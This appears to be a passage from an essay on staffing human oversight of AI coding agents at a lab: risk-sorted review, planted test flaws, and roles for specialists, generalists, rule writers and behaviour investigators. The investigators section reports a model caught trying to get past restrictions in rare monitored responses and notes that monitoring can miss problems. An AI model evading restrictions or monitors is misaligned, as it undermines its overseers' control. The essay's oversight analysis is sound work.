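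The random check is never the most efficient way to catch flaws, but without it the lab wouldn't know how many flaws the generalists miss. The check is slow, though, and would turn up only about nine missed flaws in three months. The lab could find out sooner by planting known flaws in the queue, provided they were as hard to spot as real ones.

A lab can do better by sorting changes according to what they could damage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes affect critical code, such as the software that monitors agents, and flaws are equally common everywhere. Specialists read all 100, and generalists read the other 900 first. This catches 11.5 flaws in 349 hours, as many as the random-check arrangement and in slightly less time. But it misses a flaw in critical code only about once every five weeks, compared with nearly once a week under the random check. Sorting the changes requires someone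 who knows the system well enough to say which code is critical.

If better agents make flaws ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the thresholds in the table rise about tenfold. Having specialists read everything is then worthwhile only where a missed flaw would waste more than about 1,000 hours. A flaw that ruined the training of a large model could easily waste that much time, but most flaws wouldn't. As agents improve, a lab therefore has good reason to assign specialists to less and less of the code, as long as it gives the agents work of similar difficulty.

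### Whom to hire

Domain specialists are worth paying for where the AI's mistakes look plausible, as in the mammogram experiments. At a lab, the specialists would be people who know how training runs fail or what an experiment can prove.

AI models are also useful for choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest an alternative. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that AI could help many researchers avoid detours, but that a lab's research would suffer if AI could overrule a researcher who is on the right track.

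**Generalists with AI tools** are easier to find, and they suit the first reading. They need enough context knowledge to recognise when a change affects something important. A long-serving engineer at the lab may have this without being a specialist. The main risk is that generalists adopt the AI's conclusion. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that it could help to show them the AI's evidence without its verdict.

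**People who write specifications and rubrics** can prevent flaws instead of catching them one at a time. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that wrote no code by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure, so the engineers' main job became providing these and breaking large goals into smaller ones. When an agent at Anthropic discovers a new kind of bug, the company updates its coding agents' instructions.

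In the illustration, specialists who read everything spend about 56 hours for each flaw they catch. A specialist who spent 40 hours writing a rule that prevented one flaw a week would do better than that in the first week, and the rule would keep preventing flaws afterward. Outside annotators can supply general knowledge of a field, but a rule about the lab's own systems has to come from someone who knows those systems. A mistake in the rule would affect every change the agents made.

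**Investigators of agent behaviour** check whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have, even if the result is sound. Anthropic says its monitoring found Claude Opus 5 trying to get past restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Someone reading random responses at one a minute would need, on average, more than 160 hours to find one. Investigators therefore have to start from automated alerts. They need to know how AI systems fail, and to understand the work well enough to tell a harmless shortcut from a serious one. They also have to test the alerts, because monitoring can miss problems. Zvi points out that Anthropic overlooked a problem in its own tests until an incident at OpenAI prompted a wider search.

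If a lab sorted changes by risk as in the illustration, it would need about four full-time generalists and five specialists to review 1,000 changes a week, besides its specification writers and investigators. Suppose an AI took over the generalists' reading and flagged 90% of the flawed changes instead of 60%, with no more false alarms. The lab would catch 16.4 flaws a week instead of 11.5 and would no longer need the four generalists. It would still need the five specialists, because they would have slightly more flagged changes to read. But if engineers learned to be specialists by working as generalists, the lab would have to find another way to train new specialists.
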